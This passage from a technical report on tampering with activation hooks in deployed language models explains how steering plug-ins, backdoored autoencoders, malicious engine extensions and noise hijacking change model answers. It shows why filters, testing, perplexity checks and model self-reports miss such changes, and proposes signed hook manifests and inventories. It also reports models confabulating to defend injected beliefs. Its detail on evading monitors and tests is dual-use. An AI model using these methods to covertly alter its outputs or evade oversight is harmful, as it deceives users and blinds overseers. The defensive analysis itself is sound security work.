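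The runtime result is harder to interpret. In the introduction, Yan and colleagues say that the libraries lack operation logs and monitoring for unusual residual streams, but their table instead has columns for identity verification, filtering and perplexity. They say in the results section that weight-integrity checks, semantic filtering and perplexity detection "fail" for all eight libraries. "Fail" could mean that the libraries lack these checks or that the checks run and miss an attack, and the table alone supports only the first reading.

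Some of these counts are less alarming than they look. A steering library has to be able to write to the network's layers, so it is not surprising that all eight can. Most deployers would put prompt and answer filters elsewhere in the serving stack. The missing signatures and integrity checks seem more serious, because without them a user can't easily tell whether a file has changed since its release. A limit on the size of a change would also be useful, although a small vector in the wrong direction can still do harm.

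In laboratory tests, Yan and colleagues showed that a steering plug-in could make a model refuse harmful requests, as advertised, while also making it promote brands. In their headline case, the model named the chosen brand in 97.8% of its answers to neutral consumer questions, compared with 26.7% without the plug-in.

### Other laboratory attacks

Haoran Wang and Kai Shu's Trojan Activation Attack (2023) adds malicious steering vectors to a model's activations to produce behaviour the attacker has chosen. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues point out in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that attacks of this kind generally need direct access to the model's hidden states or to the inference process. In the table's terms, the attacker already has code in the serving process or controls the machine.

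Ahlers and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who supplies a single data file and has no access afterwards. The file contains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits an activation into features, many of them interpretable, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Deployers can steer a model by editing the features. The rebuilt activation replaces the original, so the autoencoder acts as a write hook even when nobody edits the features.

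The researchers changed only the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the activation, and left the model's weights and the deployer's inference code alone. They tested altered autoencoders on three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and got the models to insert a harmless line that prints "Hello World" into programs without being asked. In another version, the line was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year. Success varied between models and layers. For any given activation, the altered autoencoder found exactly the same features as the original, so inspecting the features would not have exposed the change. A deployer who had a trusted copy of the original file could have detected the change by comparing the two files.

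A code supplier can tamper with inference through an extension to the serving software. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, an engine for training and running models that accepts add-ons from other companies to support their chips. Most of their experiments attack training, but one changes a clean model's output scores during inference. Five malware scanners did not flag the extension. It uses the same kinds of operations as a legitimate optimiser and avoids opening network connections or starting other programs, which security software might notice.

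What an extension can access depends on the framework. ONNX Runtime gives a registered optimiser broad access during training, including to weights. In PyTorch, code in the same process gets comparable access through the documented hooks. A plug-in for TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference engine, receives only the inputs declared for its own operation. Steering libraries could similarly give a plug-in access only to the layers it declares. This would help against a faulty plug-in, but a hostile one that runs as ordinary code in the same process could still bypass the restriction.

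Rahaman and colleagues also argue that signatures and reproducible builds (which let others confirm that a program was built from its published source) show which package someone installed, but not what it does to the model's numbers. An honest publisher's signature still helps detect a file that someone swapped on its way to the user.

An attacker can control the output without touching an activation. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on image generators, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A poisoned package replaced the function that supplies the noise. When the user entered a prompt the attacker had prepared for, the generator reproduced the attacker's chosen image in all 100 trials, with the model file unchanged. Every declared hook could have run correctly. Language models usually pick tokens using random numbers too,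 so hook integrity doesn't rule out a manipulated answer.

### Compromises of deployed software

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe anyone tampering with activation hooks in a deployed system. Attackers compromised AI serving software several times in 2026, but in the cases with detailed public accounts they were after passwords and access keys.

The closest case involved Xinference, an open-source framework for running models. In April 2026, attackers published three malicious versions on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, found that the malicious code ran whenever a program imported the package, including when the service started. It launched a separate background process that collected and uploaded cloud credentials, private keys and other secrets, but it installed no backdoor. The code carried the signature of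 a hacking group called TeamPCP, which denied involvement. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, the releases followed a malicious code contribution that stole secrets from the project's build system.

That malware first ran inside the process that loads the serving software, then launched a process of its own. An attacker running code in the first process could have registered or removed hooks.

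LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many providers, was compromised twice in the same year. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* says that two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on March 24. In the second compromise, in October, LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid.

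Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how this happened. In May, the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to obtain a token with control over all the company's code repositories. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve one. On October 21, the attacker did both with stolen tokens. (Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.)

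The malicious version was available on PyPI for under two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the credential theft to "Python startup hooks", which make code run whenever Python starts and are unrelated to activation hooks. Martin reports that the malware was designed to run even when the program being started never used LiteLLM. If a bank had installed the gateway and its inference engine in the same Python environment, the malware would probably have run in the engine's processes too. Keeping the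 two in separate containers would have prevented that.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks on Wiz's decoy servers, where intruders stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, the caching tool that can also store hidden states. If an operator made LMCache's multiprocess server reachable over the network, outsiders could run code on it without logging in. The report concerns a vulnerability, not a known break-in.

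Attackers may have ignored hooks because stolen credentials are useful within hours and against almost any company, while tampering with a hook is useful only to an attacker who wants to change a particular model's answers. Also, few deployers are known to use hooks. But the lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since a deployer who never checks which hooks run would probably not notice.

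## Why input filters, output logs and behavioural tests miss hooks

Most deployers run some checks, such as filtering prompts, comparing the model file's hash with the published one, logging answers and running test questions. Prompt filters and hash checks miss a hook because it doesn't change the prompts or the weights. A hook may change the answers, but the answers alone don't show what changed them, and test questions can easily miss a hook that acts on few requests.

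### Checks on the prompt and the weights

An input filter computes its verdict from the prompt $x$, and a checkpoint hash depends only on the weights $\theta$. Call them $F(x)$ and $H(\theta)$. The answer depends on more than that:

$$\text{answer} = G(\theta,\ x,\ E(x),\ r)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the set of executed hooks and $r$ stands for the random numbers used to pick tokens. $E(x)$ appears in neither $F(x)$ nor $H(\theta)$, so adding or dropping a hook cannot change either result. A filter might block a prompt that would have triggered a malicious hook, but it would block the same prompt if the hook did not exist.

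According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A customer who could hash the weights would get the same value for both.

### Two systems that give the same answers

An output log is more promising, since a write hook can change the text it records, but it is hard to trace that text back to its cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists eight components that shape what a deployed model writes, including the weights, later training, hidden instructions, retrieved documents, activation steering and sampling settings. Someone who reads only the answers sees the combined effect of all eight.

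Camargo proves that the answers can't settle which component is responsible, using changes to the model's output scores. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant which of three products to choose, and the model gives them the probabilities $P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Someone who wants to promote the second product would prefer $Q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. The software turns a score $z(w)$ into a probability by computing $e^{z(w)}$ and dividing by the total for all tokens. Adding $s(w)$ to a score therefore multiplies that token's share by $e^{s(w)}$. The right amount to add is

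$$s(w) = \ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

| Product | Old probability | Added to the score | Multiplies the share by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | +0.51 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose another company trains a model whose own scores give $Q$, and serves it unchanged. Both systems recommend the second product half the time, and a tester can't tell them apart however many questions they ask. The same construction works for any $P$ and $Q$, as long as $P$ gives some probability to every token that $Q$ does. It also extends to whole answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the change can be different at each step.

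In eager PyTorch code, a forward hook on the layer that computes the scores could make exactly this change. Camargo argues that the result extends "conceptually" to activation steering, but the proof itself covers only output scores, so hooks deeper in the network need their own argument. For a constant steering vector, that argument takes one line. The last operation in a block's MLP multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and may add a fixed vector $b$, called the bias. If a hook then adds $a \cdot v$, the result is

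$$Wh + b + a v = Wh + b', \qquad \text{where } b' = b + a v.$$

*Why Steering Works* (2026) also describes steering as an adjustment to the bias. Because the residual stream is a sum, adding the vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the output of the whole block. The bank's model with the steering hook is therefore equivalent to the same model with no hook and $4v$ added to the bias in block 14. From that block's output onward, the two produce the same activations for every prompt, apart from rounding, and therefore the same answers.

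*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) adds a qualification: a constant vector cannot be absorbed into the weight matrix itself. (Any matrix turns a vector of zeros into zeros, so no matrix can supply a constant.) The equivalent model must have a bias at that point, and many current models have none there, so it would need one extra vector of parameters. Someone who sees only answers has no way to check for it. Another common write hook doesn't need the bias. It removes a direction $d$, a vector of length 1, from the output of a matrix, and changing the matrix has the same effect:

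$$Wh - d\,(d^{\top} W h) = (W - d d^{\top} W)\,h$$

The bias argument covers hooks that add the same vector at every token. A hook that acts only on some tokens or under certain conditions is not equivalent to a constant bias, but Camargo's construction still applies to whatever probabilities the hook produces.

### What a known reference adds

Both proofs are about finding the cause of a behaviour (attribution), and they don't rule out detecting that something has changed. If the bank knows that its declared system should give $P$, and the endpoint reveals its probabilities, a single request is enough to show the difference. With text alone, the bank would have to ask repeatedly. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 50 answers would usually be enough to detect that a product comes up 50% of the time instead of the expected 30%.

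Camargo draws the same distinction and names several ways around the limit, including access to token probabilities, running a reference system and attestation. Recomputation, which runs a request again on a trusted copy, needs such a reference system. Most customers and outside auditors don't have one, and they don't know $P$ or the exact settings. Companies also update their systems often, so last month's answers are a poor substitute.

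Even a clear difference between $P$ and $Q$ doesn't show that a hook caused it. A new hidden instruction, a changed sampling setting or an updated checkpoint could also have changed $P$ to $Q$. A deployer who controls the servers can tolerate this, because an unexplained alarm is still a reason to investigate. It matters more to a regulator who has to show that a company steered its model towards a sponsor.

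### Hooks that act on few requests

A behavioural test works only if it sets off the hook. Let $p$ be the share of requests on which a hook acts. One random test misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

It takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of triggering a hook that acts on 1% of requests. If the hook acts on 0.1% of requests, it takes 2,995, and a tester who stops after 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it.

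In practice, the tester will often need more tests. The formula counts a test as a success whenever the hook acts, but the tester also has to recognise the changed answer as abnormal. If the tester notices half the time, the effective $p$ is 0.0005 and the number of tests rises to 5,990. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real traffic. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems whose trigger is rare in tests and common in use, such as a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it often snows.

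Srivastava also considers testers who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, which doesn't help much in the worst case. If a suitable random function scatters the triggers among all possible prompts, $m$ tests hit one with probability at most $mp$, however the tester chooses them. For $p = 0.001$ and 100 tests, the probability is at most 10%. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could also build a trigger that only the holder of a secret can set off and that no tester with realistic computing power would find.

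Most real triggers are probably easier to find than this, because someone who wants to influence answers usually has a particular topic in mind. A tester who suspects that a hook promotes a brand can ask about that kind of product and get a much higher $p$. The proofs cover the worst case, which matters mainly if the person who installed the hook expects a test.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards that would have been hard to find by random testing. The first version of its system card for Claude Fable 5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models and that users would not see. The methods listed were changes to the prompt, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need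 to send 9,985 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering them at least once. The affected traffic was also concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so an auditor whose requests looked like an ordinary company's might never have triggered them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Under the revised system card, such requests in Anthropic's apps go to an older model and the user gets a notice. For Anthropic, any steering vector in the first version was a declared hook, so this was not an integrity failure. But a user who received a weaker answer could not have told from it whether the cause was an altered prompt, a steering vector, fine-tuning or an ordinary model error.

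The revised card also describes early prototypes that caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of distress. Anthropic took these measurements to study the model's welfare, and they don't show whether a user could have detected the launched version. They do suggest that a developer with time to refine a runtime change can remove some of its visible side effects.

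### A missing probe

A read hook doesn't edit activations. If the bank's risk probe doesn't run, the output log therefore changes only for requests that the probe would have stopped, apart from the rounding effects that Yu and colleagues measured.

A deployer who counts stops in the logs would soon notice if the probe disappeared completely. If the probe normally stops one request in 2,000, the bank should expect about five stops in 10,000 requests, and the chance of seeing none while the probe is working is below 1%. Partial failures are harder to detect. If the probe runs on only half of the requests, the bank should expect two or three stops instead of five, but a working probe often produces a count that low by chance. The count may also be low because fraudsters are less active that week.

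A deployer can also send a test request that the probe ought to stop. This is a much better test than random sampling, because $p$ is close to 1 when the probe is missing. However, the model might refuse the request even without the probe, and that refusal could look like a successful stop. A successful stop also only shows that the probe ran on that request, since PyTorch's guards and vLLM's batching rules can let a hook run on some requests and not others. An attacker who can recognise the test requests can also leave the probe on for just those requests.

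### A biased diffusion model

*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests an undeclared write hook. It uses diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many forward passes instead of writing one token after another. The attacker has taken over one part of the serving software and can attach hooks to the residual stream through it. The attacker can read activations, add vectors of limited size and see the model's intermediate probabilities for each answer, but cannot inspect the weights or train the model. The attack does not change the weights, the prompt or the sampler.

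The main experiment used 400 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The questions are ambiguous, like one about which of two job applicants is better qualified when the text doesn't give their qualifications. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The attacker wanted the model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, to choose the Black person instead. The researchers presented each question with its options in three rotated orders, for a total of 1,200 prompts. They measured the target gap, which is how much more often the model chose the target group than the other group in the question.

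The gap was 1.8 percentage points without the hook and 16.7 points with it. The share of correct "can't tell" answers fell from 76.3% to 48.1%, and the share of invalid outputs (not beginning with an answer letter) rose from 0% to 7.8%. Preparing and running the attack took about 40 minutes on one GPU.

An output monitor could have caught some of this. Invalid outputs are the easiest sign to spot, because recognising them doesn't require knowing the attacker's aim. At a rate of 7.8%, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 37 answers. The fall in "can't tell" answers is also large enough to show up in a few dozen questions, but only if the deployer keeps a fixed set of ambiguous questions and knows how the model used to answer them. In ordinary traffic, a monitor would first have to identify the ambiguous questions. Measuring the gap would also require knowing which groups to compare.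 Hashmi and colleagues recommend probing the live endpoint with a fixed set of questions and watching for fewer abstentions and more invalid outputs.

Those two signs are less dependable than the main result suggests. The same attack gave these results for other models and target groups:

| Model and target group | Target gap, in points | "Can't tell" answers | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
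| LLaDA-8B, Black | 1.8 → 16.7 | 76.3% → 48.1% | 0% → 7.8% |
| LLaDA-8B, Arab | −0.2 → 22.3 | 69.8% → 16.0% | 0% → 9.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, old people | −5.5 → 31.8 | 50.2% → 9.9% | 0% → 9.3% |
| LLaDA-MoE, Black | 3.0 → 23.3 | 66.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Dream-7B, Black | 3.3 → 7.5 | 58.7% → 58.3% | 0% → 0% |

On Dream-7B, the researchers kept the steering weak so that the outputs would stay valid. The model shifted 4.2 points towards the target group, and neither warning sign appeared. A shift that small might still satisfy an attacker who influences many decisions. By contrast, for three more target groups on LLaDA-8B, over 15% of the outputs were invalid, and the researchers counted those runs as failures.

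Test design also affects what a monitor would find. On LLaDA-8B, the gap was 39.5 points when the target group was option A and averaged 5.3 when it was B or C. An auditor who always used the same answer order could have greatly overestimated the bias or nearly missed it. On a second benchmark, about stigmatised groups, 17.4% of the attacked model's outputs were invalid under the strict rule, but 1.4% were invalid under a looser rule that also accepted answers written out in words. Most of the outputs that failed the strict rule would therefore probably have looked fine to a human reader.

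The experiment was also artificial because the attacker knew in advance which letter stood for the target group in each question. A real attacker would have to work that out from the prompt. The researchers didn't test free-form answers.

### Perplexity checks

One objection is that steering pushes a model into unusual states, so its text should come out odd. A monitor could look for this by computing each answer's perplexity with an unsteered model. None of the eight steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited appears to include such a check, but a deployer could add one.

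It would catch heavy-handed steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports how well a steered model predicted a standard set of Wikipedia text. With one steering vector, perplexity was about 8 at a strength of 0.5, 48 at 1 and 276 at 1.5. With another it reached 401. A model in that state would be nearly useless, and users would complain before the monitor raised an alarm. (This version of the check runs the served model on a fixed text and needs its token probabilities, which many endpoints don't provide.)

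Moderate steering is harder to catch with a perplexity threshold. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the average perplexity of the answers was 2.27 without steering and 2.48 with it. Ordinary answers differ from one another by far more than that, so a threshold that caught the steered answers would also flag a great many others. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that concentrates a small change on the most sensitive layers and tokens. It reports large shifts in traits such as flattery and hallucination, while the text stayed coherent and the model kept its general abilities.

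Steering can lower perplexity. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formal or complex language gave answers with 0.72 to 0.90 times the usual perplexity, because the model fell back on generic phrases. Very strong steering sometimes made the model repeat itself, which also kept perplexity low because repeated words are easy to predict. At one setting, a tenth of the answers got stuck in loops, but average perplexity was only 1.15 times normal. A monitor should therefore check for repetition and unusually low perplexity as well as high perplexity.

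Pletenev also trained classifiers to separate steered from unsteered text, using two small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Pletenev scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random steered text above a random unsteered one, where 0.5 is guessing. The classifier that read a model's activations on the text scored between 0.51 and 0.65 when the added vector was a tenth as long as the activation. At four times that strength, with a vector in a random direction, it scored 0.86 on one model and 0.97 on the other. These results appear to be for text that a program had already paraphrased, so a monitor reading the original might do better. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the steering it was meant to detect, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

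Perplexity can't reveal a missing hook. If the bank's steering hook fails, the assistant writes like the ordinary model, so its text has normal perplexity under a clean copy of that model. If the probe fails, the text doesn't change.

### Asking the model

Another objection is that a model might detect the steering and report it. This is somewhat plausible, and several groups tested it in 2025 and 2026, usually by adding a vector that represents a word such as "bread" and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought.

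Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic's models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible, mainly in Google's Gemma 3. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report injections. Their detection rates vary enormously with the conditions:

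| Source | Model and conditions | Detected injections | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, told about injections, best layer and strength | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, asked only if anything was unusual | 2 of 50 | not given |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, told about injections | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
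| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, default prompt | 0.3% | not given |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, after reading that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | 0.6 points above default |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | 7.9% | not given |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | The same, trained to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

If false reports are rare, a rate of 20% can still be useful because the deployer can ask again. If the attempts were independent, 14 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one correct report. But they probably aren't independent, because some vectors are much harder to detect than others. At the strength that worked best on Gemma, the model reported about 66% of injections for one half of the concepts and about 9% for the other half. Zero false reports in 100 trials is also compatible with a false-report rate of up to 3%,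 and at that rate 14 questions would produce at least one false report about a third of the time.

A model can appear to detect an injected vector when the injection has only made it more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a vector into Llama 3.1 8B made it lean towards "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, and equally so when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1, a larger model, and found no such lean, so its detections seem to be real. Opus 4.1 is older than Fable 5, and newer models may do better.

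Training gives the highest detection rates, but only for familiar kinds of vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models on vectors computed as the difference between a concept prompt and neutral ones. Gemma 2 9B still detected vectors built by other methods if they pointed in a similar direction. It detected only 1% to 9% of three kinds that did not, and none of the random ones, so an attacker could evade detection by choosing an unfamiliar kind. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling the training's effect down by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. In all five models tested for resistance to steering, steering towards a wrong answer worked more often after the training than before.

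Some models defend the result of an edit instead of reporting the edit. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) changed what models with 7 to 32 billion parameters believed their own request was. The models failed to notice the edit and made up justifications for the false version. Whether frontier models would do the same is an open question.

Asking a model about its hooks has problems that better introspection wouldn't solve. The bank steers its assistant on purpose, so the assistant could honestly say it is being steered whether or not someone has added a vector to the declared one. A hook that acts only on certain customer requests is inactive when the deployer asks about steering. A probe only reads activations, so the model can't detect that one is missing. An attacker with a write hook can also edit activations in the layers that produce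 the model's report. Removing one direction from Gemma's activations raised its reporting rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, so an attacker could presumably lower the rate by adding to that direction.

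## Hook inventories: comparing what is attached with what was declared

A deployer who controls the server can list the hooks in the running program and compare them with the ones they declared, without having to infer the hooks from the model's answers. Such a hook inventory requires the declaration to be written as a signed manifest, a file that software can check.

### The signed manifest

The bank's manifest could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

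| Field | Steering hook | Risk probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | checkpoint `a83c` | checkpoint `a83c` |
| Place | output of block 14, every token | output of block 20, last token of the prompt |
| Read or write | write | read |
| Code hash | `7c1e` | `b20f` |
| Data hash | `93ad` (the vector $v$) | `5e07` (the weights $w$ and offset $b$) |
| Setting | strength 4 | stop the request above 0.9 |
| Order | only hook at this place | only hook at this place |
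| Requests in scope | all customer requests | all customer requests |

The manifest also has to state that its list of hooks is complete, because otherwise an extra hook would not contradict it. One signature should cover the whole file, so that deleting any entry makes the signature invalid.

IBM's configuration files already hold some of these fields, but the example Ko and colleagues publish identifies the model only by name and contains no hashes or signature.

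The data hash needs a fixed format. If the vector's file holds 32-bit numbers and the engine converts them to 16 bits, the copy in memory has a different hash even though nobody has tampered with it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a filter that hashes the template around each prompt and compares the result with a trusted reference. Before hashing, the filter standardizes whitespace and line endings and removes comments, so that harmless edits don't raise an alarm. Changing whitespace this way would be unsafe for hook code written in Python, where indentation decides which lines an "if" controls.

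Camargo proposes a broader manifest for the whole deployed system, with one hash each for the weights, the hidden instructions, the retrieval system, the activation interventions, the rules that adjust output scores, and the sampler. A company could publish these six hashes without revealing what they cover, and authorised auditors could check whether the system had changed between its evaluation and its use. Camargo also wants a signed log of every change, because the same model can behave differently on two dates. Camargo does not implement or test the proposal.

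For hooks, a single hash of all the activation interventions is too coarse. It would change if the bank halved the steering strength and also if an intruder swapped the vector, and the auditor would see only that something had changed. It is also unclear whether a probe counts as an "intervention", since it edits nothing. The bank could solve both problems by using the hash of its full hook manifest for that item and showing the manifest itself to auditors. (The file should include a long random value. Without one, an outsider could guess likely settings, hash them and look for a match.)

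### Formats to build on

Deployers can sign the manifest using an existing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which lists every file in a bundle with its hash and puts one signature over the list. The bundle can hold settings files as well as weights, so a supplier could sign a hook plug-in's code, steering vectors and probe weights together. The format reserves a section for custom fields, which might hold the hooks' layers and strengths, but as of June 2025 that section was not yet supported. Until it is, the hook manifest can be one of the signed files.

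*BadEngram* (2026) tests this kind of check against an attack on the memory components in some language models. Before the model loads, a verifier checks the manifest's signature, recomputes each file's hash, and rejects missing, additional or modified files. It accepted an untouched production checkpoint and rejected the attacked one, flagging exactly the six altered groups of weights. The attack left the memory table unchanged, so hashing only the table would have missed it. It is easy to make the same mistake with hooks by hashing the steering vector but not the code that applies it.

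A signature doesn't help if the publisher signs something malicious, as LiteLLM's own release pipeline did in October. *BadEngram* acknowledges this limit and adds that the check can't detect changes made after it runs. But most steering plug-ins lack even this protection. Yan and colleagues found no signature or hash check in any of the eight libraries they audited.

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components that software can read. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardises a popular format, with types for machine-learning models and for running systems with their configuration. A deployer could record an activation hook as a source code or configuration component, although the format has no separate type for hooks. A bill can also state whether its list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness, and record both the intended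 deployment and what actually happened, which would suit an inventory well. The standard defines no way to enforce that a bill is accurate, so the deployer still has to build the listing and the comparison.

### Listing what is attached

The inventory of attached hooks starts with PyTorch's hook tables. Each module has separate tables for hooks that run before and after its `forward` function. PyTorch's *torch.compiler nn module* also lists tables for backward hooks, which matter only in training, and for state-dict hooks, which run when a program saves or loads weights through PyTorch's standard method. The inventory should include the loading hooks, because one could alter the weights in memory after the file has passed its hash check.

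The global hook tables are quick to read. Global forward hooks in PyTorch are meant only for debugging and profiling, so any that appear on a production server need an explanation.

The listing should also include the engine's plug-ins. vLLM identifies each one by a group, a name and the function it registers, and the listing should record all three with a hash of the package. It has to cover every process, because some groups of plug-ins load in only one, according to Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*. The deployer can also prevent some undeclared plug-ins from loading. vLLM loads plug-ins that add web addresses to the server only if the operator names them, and setting the list of approved names to match the manifest applies the same rule to the other groups.

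The tables can differ from the declared hooks even on a healthy server. The simplified code in Ko and colleagues' paper, written for eager mode, registers a hook on every attention module whose name fits a pattern. Settings sent with each request then determine which layers the hook saves. The published configuration selects heads in 13 layers, so comparing the tables with it could flag an undeclared hook on each of the remaining attention layers. In the plug-in's default mode, the tables can be empty, and the same comparison would then report every declared hook as missing. An inventory for this plug-in therefore also has to cover its capture buffers and wrapped functions.

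A hash of a hook's own code can miss changes in the functions it calls. Each entry that the simplified code adds to a table is a one-line function that calls `qkv_hook` to do the work, so its hash would stay the same if someone rewrote `qkv_hook`. It is safer to hash all the package's files and check that the function in the table came from them.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Check the manifest's signature, and the hashes of the model, code, vector and settings files it covers.
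2. For each declared hook, look for an attached hook at the same place. If there is none, report an omission.
3. Where there is one, compare the code, data, settings and order. A different order is a misplacement, and any other difference is a substitution.
4. Report every attached hook that matched no declared hook as an addition. If its hashes equal those of a missing hook, the hook has probably moved, and the two reports become one misplacement.

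Suppose the bank's server has three faults at once. The probe is missing, another vector has replaced $v$, and someone has attached an extra hook at block 9.

| Place | Manifest | Listing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 9 | nothing | code `d411` | addition |
| Block 14 | code `7c1e`, data `93ad`, strength 4 | code `7c1e`, data `20bb`, strength 4 | substitution |
| Block 20 | code `b20f`, data `5e07`, threshold 0.9 | nothing | omission |

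The place field exposes the missing probe, because the manifest has an entry for block 20 and the listing has none. Only the data hash exposes the changed vector, since the code, the strength and even the file path can all stay the same. The extra hook conflicts with no individual entry, so detecting it depends on the statement that the list is complete. A tool that checked only the bank's two entries would miss the hook at block 9.

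Some manifest fields can't be checked against a hook table. A table entry looks the same whether the hook reads or writes, so the reliability of the probe's "read" label depends on the review of the code behind hash `b20f`. Which requests are in scope can depend on settings sent with each request, and the code that stops a fraudulent request may be in the application, outside the engine.

### When to take the listing, and what to do about a mismatch

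The deployer should list the attached hooks right after loading the model, when the listing can catch a mistyped layer name, and again after compilation. If the two listings differ, someone changed the hooks in between, and the compiled graph may not match either listing, because graphs can ignore later changes to the hook tables. The deployer should take another listing after every change of settings.

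Random checks are needed as well, since hooks can arrive at any time. The vLLM method in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* runs a function of the caller's choice on the live model, and Khatri's library attaches its hooks only when a request needs them. If checks come at random moments, on average every $T$ minutes, an extra hook that stays attached for $d$ minutes is present for at least one of them with probability

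$$1 - e^{-d/T}.$$

With $T = 10$, the checks would have a 39% chance of catching a hook attached for 5 minutes and a 95% chance of catching one attached for 30 minutes. A fixed schedule would be worse against an attacker who knew it, because they could detach the hook before each check.

Code inside the serving process has to read the tables, but it shouldn't be part of the plug-in under inspection. The comparison can run on another machine, which holds the manifest and the key for checking its signature. An operator who rents out the server could then list the attached hooks while the bank compares them with the manifest.

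The response to a mismatch depends on when it appears. If it appears before the server takes requests, the server can refuse to start. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a vLLM system that does this and hosts probes and similar detectors. At startup, the system confirms that it captures each declared activation at the declared module and width, that each capture ran while the engine was starting, and that it supports the engine's settings. If any check fails, the server doesn't start, and the operator learns which check failed.

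On a server already in use, the bank should stop sending requests to the affected process, save the listing and restart from clean files. Putting the missing hook back in the table is not enough if the engine is running a compiled graph. The bank should also review the answers sent since the last clean listing, which is another reason to check often. The template filter in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* instead responds to a mismatch by continuing with a neutral view of the input. A missing safeguard has no equally neutral fallback, because an attacker would want the model to run without its probe.

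### Changes that no hook table lists

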